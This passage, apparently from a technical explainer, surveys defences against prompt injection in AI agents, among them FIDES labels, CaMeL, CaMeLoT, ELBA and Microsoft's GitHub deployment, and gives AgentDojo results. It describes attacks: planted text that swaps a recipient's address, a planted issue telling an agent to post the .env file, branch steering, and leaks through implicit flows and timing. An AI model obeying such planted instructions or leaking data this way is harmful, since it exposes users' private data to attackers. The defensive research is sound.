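1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES puts the untrusted text into a variable.
2. The agent has a separate, *quarantined* model read the variable and answer yes or no. This model has no tools.
3. The agent reveals the answer to the main model.
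4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
5. The agent calls the calendar tool with that variable, and FIDES checks the labels before the call runs.

The yes or no in step 3 comes from untrusted mail, so a strict policy would block step 5. FIDES therefore also labels data with its type, and a developer can write a policy that allows a single yes or no from an untrusted source. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, though a stranger can still determine the answer.

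The guarantee is called *explicit secrecy*. Take any series of actions by the agent, and let g be its combined effect on stored data. If two starting states d₁ and d₂ differ only in their secrets, the attacker must see the same result from both:

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂),

where =_L means "equal in everything the attacker can see". This is weaker than noninterference, because it holds the series of actions fixed. An attacker who learns something from which actions the agent chose is outside the guarantee.

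Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's request, the system instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels are right. Assuming trustworthy tool descriptions excludes tool poisoning, so a host that uses FIDES still has to vet its tools. In the published algorithm, code outside the language model checks the policy and aborts a call that fails. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) conflicts with this when it objects that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the model.

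### What FIDES blocked on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o and no defence, the planted instructions succeeded 152 times by the researchers' count. Against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, 21 succeeded, about as many as against a filter that removes unneeded tools (20). With the checks on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's own scoring program counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers inspected them and found no real violation. The program sometimes records a success when the agent attempts a call, even if the policy then blocks it.

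AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This meant that no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. The zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, as FIDES guarantees, but not how often a company would label its own data correctly. The researchers also left out attacks that only alter the answer, such as planted text that makes the agent praise a particular hotel, because FIDES does not try to prevent them.

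The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there is no attack, using OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The "basic agent" puts everything in a single context. The last column shows the percentage of tasks that a fixed series of calls can solve regardless of what the data contain, which is roughly the most that FIDES could complete under these policies.

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Solvable by a fixed series of calls |
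|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Average | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 | 74.6 |

Label spread cuts the basic agent's task completion in Slack from 87.6% to 17.1%. Hiding data in variables recovers much of that loss, and FIDES completes 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same checks. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES is only 6.3 points worse than the basic agent with the checks switched off. A company moving from an undefended agent to FIDES with checks would lose about 23 points.

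Better models can recover some of this. In office and travel tasks, FIDES fell well short of the limit in the last column. With the weaker GPT-4o, it completed only 41% of the travel tasks, and failures often occurred because the model misused variables. In banking and Slack tasks, FIDES was already at or near the limit. Many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file or message and do what it says, which the policy forbids.

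FIDES also takes more time and computing, because each question to the quarantined model adds a turn. Costa and colleagues had not optimised the system and do not report how much more it takes.

### CaMeL writes the program first

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in 2025. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, a main model reads only the user's trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the user who wants a summary of her mail, the program could be:

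```
mails = read_new_mail()
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these messages", mails)
show_user(summary)
```

Here `ask_reader` sends text to a second model that has no tools, and only that model reads the stranger's message. The message can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a line that opens a contract or sends mail, because the main model finished writing the program before the second model read the message.

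This does not protect the values inside the program. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. A message planted in the channel can make the model that reads it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program then runs as written but sends the meeting time to the attacker. CaMeL therefore records each value's *sources* and permitted *readers*. Before each call, a Python policy checks the arguments and their records, and can refuse a recipient whose address came from a channel where anyone can post.

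CaMeL guarantees that planted text cannot add instructions to the program. The text can still change values, so the policies have to catch the harmful ones. The design assumes that the user's request and some of the tools are trustworthy, and that someone has written suitable policies.

Untrusted data can still influence which part of the program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner writes one program in advance, with a branch for every situation it predicts. An attacker who controls what appears on the screen can steer the agent into a branch that suits the attacker, such as one that leads to a malicious website. The researchers call this *branch steering* and conclude that a program fixed in advance still needs other safeguards.

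*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and tool filtering, with a comparatively modest reduction in completed tasks. The reduction comes from requests such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", because nobody can write the program before reading the list. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL can also waste work because it checks each call only when the program reaches it. If the last line of a program breaks a policy, all the earlier model and tool calls have already run.

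Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. It translates the program into a set of states and uses a standard verification tool to test every path against a rule, such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks the rule, the main model receives that path and tries to repair the program. The method allows for loops of any length, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

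### Tests that assume the model has failed

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. ELBA's agents write programs in Haskell, whose type system can restrict what a program may do. Unlike CaMeL's reader, an ELBA agent may still call tools after reading untrusted text, as long as the labels allow each call.

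The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Every model resisted all 105 attacks in both ELBA and CaMeL, even with the policies switched off, so the attacks were evidently too weak to show what the policies add. In the same tests, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on and about 15% more with them off. ELBA's developers made this comparison in one of AgentDojo's four environments.

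They then modified ELBA so that any agent that read planted text had to carry out the attacker's instructions. This removes the model's own resistance from the result. Each model had 735 attacked runs:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no policy | Attacks that succeeded, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
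| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

Even a model that obeyed the planted text often failed to reach the attacker's goal when no policies were in place. With policies, none of the 2,940 attacked runs violated the policy. The scoring program had flagged 29 of them, but the researchers reviewed these by hand and found no violations. This is the best evidence here that the protection does not depend on the model. The policies also lowered the task completion rate by 23 to 33 percentage points. This loss is comparable to that of FIDES with o1, even though these models are much newer, so much of it seems to come from the policies rather than from weak models.

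### First deployments

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A planted report contains instructions to read the `.env` settings file and post its contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so labels its context as private. The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the host blocks the comment or asks the user to approve it.

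The example also shows how coarse labels interfere with the agent's intended work. Microsoft gives the agent a file-reading tool so that it can quote relevant code in its replies, and a file-writing tool so that it can fix typos. But the reading tool labels every file as private, so the agent needs approval to comment after opening any file. The writing tool can't run in an untrusted context without approval, so the agent also needs approval to fix an error after reading the bug report that describes it. A developer could avoid the first problem by labelling files from a public repository as public.

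Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server, though users have to switch the feature on. The server marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds cannot post publicly, which would stop the attack through a public issue described earlier. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has an experimental feature that enforces such rules, but only for some of the GitHub server's tools and not for other MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol has no agreed format for labels, so Microsoft puts them in a general field for extra information and plans to propose a standard.

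### Wrong labels and code outside the tracker

If a label is wrong, a deterministic check that relies on it will give the wrong answer every time. Microsoft's framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label it, so the tool's data can go anywhere and its text can influence any action. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be untrusted. That would be safer, but an agent with many unlabelled tools would be blocked constantly.

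Even careful labels rely on guesses. Costa and colleagues assume that an email's readers are its sender and recipients, though someone may have shared it more widely. GitHub's label marks a private repository as trusted, but a colleague may have pasted a stranger's bug report into it. When a server supplies its own labels, a malicious server can mark its text as trusted, so the host has to decide which servers' labels to believe.

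The tracker also covers only the calls it can inspect. The postmark-mcp package would have passed a reader check, because its code added the attacker's address after the call. The tracker also can't inspect files that malicious code on the user's computer sends over its own connection. Stopping these attacks requires a sandbox that limits which files the code can open and which servers it can contact.

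### A legitimate reply that the rule blocks

Suppose a landlord emails the user to ask what deposit the lease records, and the user tells her agent, "Tell my landlord the deposit in the lease." Her file store lists her as the only reader of her copy. After the agent has read the email and the lease, its reply can go only to people allowed to read both: {user, landlord} ∩ {user} = {user}. The check therefore blocks the reply to the landlord, although he signed the lease and already has a right to know the figure.

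She could add him to the file's readers, but that would also release any private notes she had written in it. Releasing only the deposit safely, which security researchers call *declassification*, needs several things:

- The user's own request has to name the fact and the recipient, so that planted text can choose neither.
- The address has to come from her contacts and not from the email.
- A model without tools reads the lease alone and returns one number. If it also read the email, planted text could make it return a different one.
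- The host shows her the number and the address, and her approval covers only that message.

FIDES automates part of this. Its test policy allows a message that breaks the reader rule if the model chose the call in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended the release. With the landlord's email hidden in a variable, the agent could send the reply about the deposit without asking her to confirm. If she had instead said "Answer my landlord's questions", the agent would have to read the email to find out what to disclose. That would make the context untrusted, and the policy would block the reply. This distinction is sensible because in the second case the email's author decides which facts leave the file.

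A model in a trusted context can still include more than the user meant to share, as happened in the calls to the clinic's payment tool. Because of the exception, this policy would let the extra details through.

When Microsoft's sample policy for a chat tool cannot determine whether to release information, it asks the user and lists the accounts that would gain access. This tells the user more than a prompt that only names the tool, although names would be clearer than the account numbers it shows. They can still approve a harmful release, and the tracker will then carry it out. Zhou and colleagues argue that deterministic checks can at least reduce the number of approvals, since calls that pass need none.

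*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* divides recipients into trusted, untrusted and unknown, and uses a further checker only for messages to unknown recipients. The checker has access to every record that may have influenced the message, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references that a filter on the outgoing text would miss. But recognising a paraphrase takes judgement, so this step is less certain than comparing two sets.

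### Leaks through the choice and timing of calls

An agent can reveal a secret without sending any of it. Suppose it reads a medical result and opens a fixed page on the attacker's site only if the result is positive. The page's address contains nothing private, so the call would pass a check on its arguments alone, but the attacker learns the diagnosis when the request arrives. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*. She describes a remedy by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton that adds the label of a condition to everything a program does because of it. The page request would then carry the medical result's label and fail the check.

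Fenton also found a case that this remedy misses when labels change as the program runs. Let a be the secret, and let b and c begin as false with public labels:

```
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If a is true, the program skips the first assignment. The variable c is still false and public, so the second line sets b to true with a public label. If a is false, the first line sets c to true with a secret label, so the program skips the second assignment and b stays false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to a but labeled public. The tracker misses this leak because it updates labels only when an assignment runs, and here the information passes through a skipped assignment.

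A blocked call can leak information in a similar way. Denning notes that a program could reveal a secret number x by deliberately breaking the rules x times, if the attacker can read a log of the violations. If an agent regularly sends requests to an attacker's site, the attacker could notice when they stop and infer that the agent has read something private.

Costa and colleagues accept leaks of this kind because, to prevent them all, FIDES would have to forbid almost any call that an attacker can observe once the agent has used a tool that can read private data. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which proposes a rival tracker, NeuroTaint, reports that FIDES missed 23 of 40 implicit flows, while NeuroTaint missed 3. FIDES also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where no data had passed on, while NeuroTaint did so in 1. NeuroTaint's developers obtained these results on their own test cases,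 but the flows FIDES missed are consistent with what explicit secrecy leaves out.

The guarantee doesn't cover timing either. If an agent takes longer to process a long file, the delay before its next request reveals something about the file's length.
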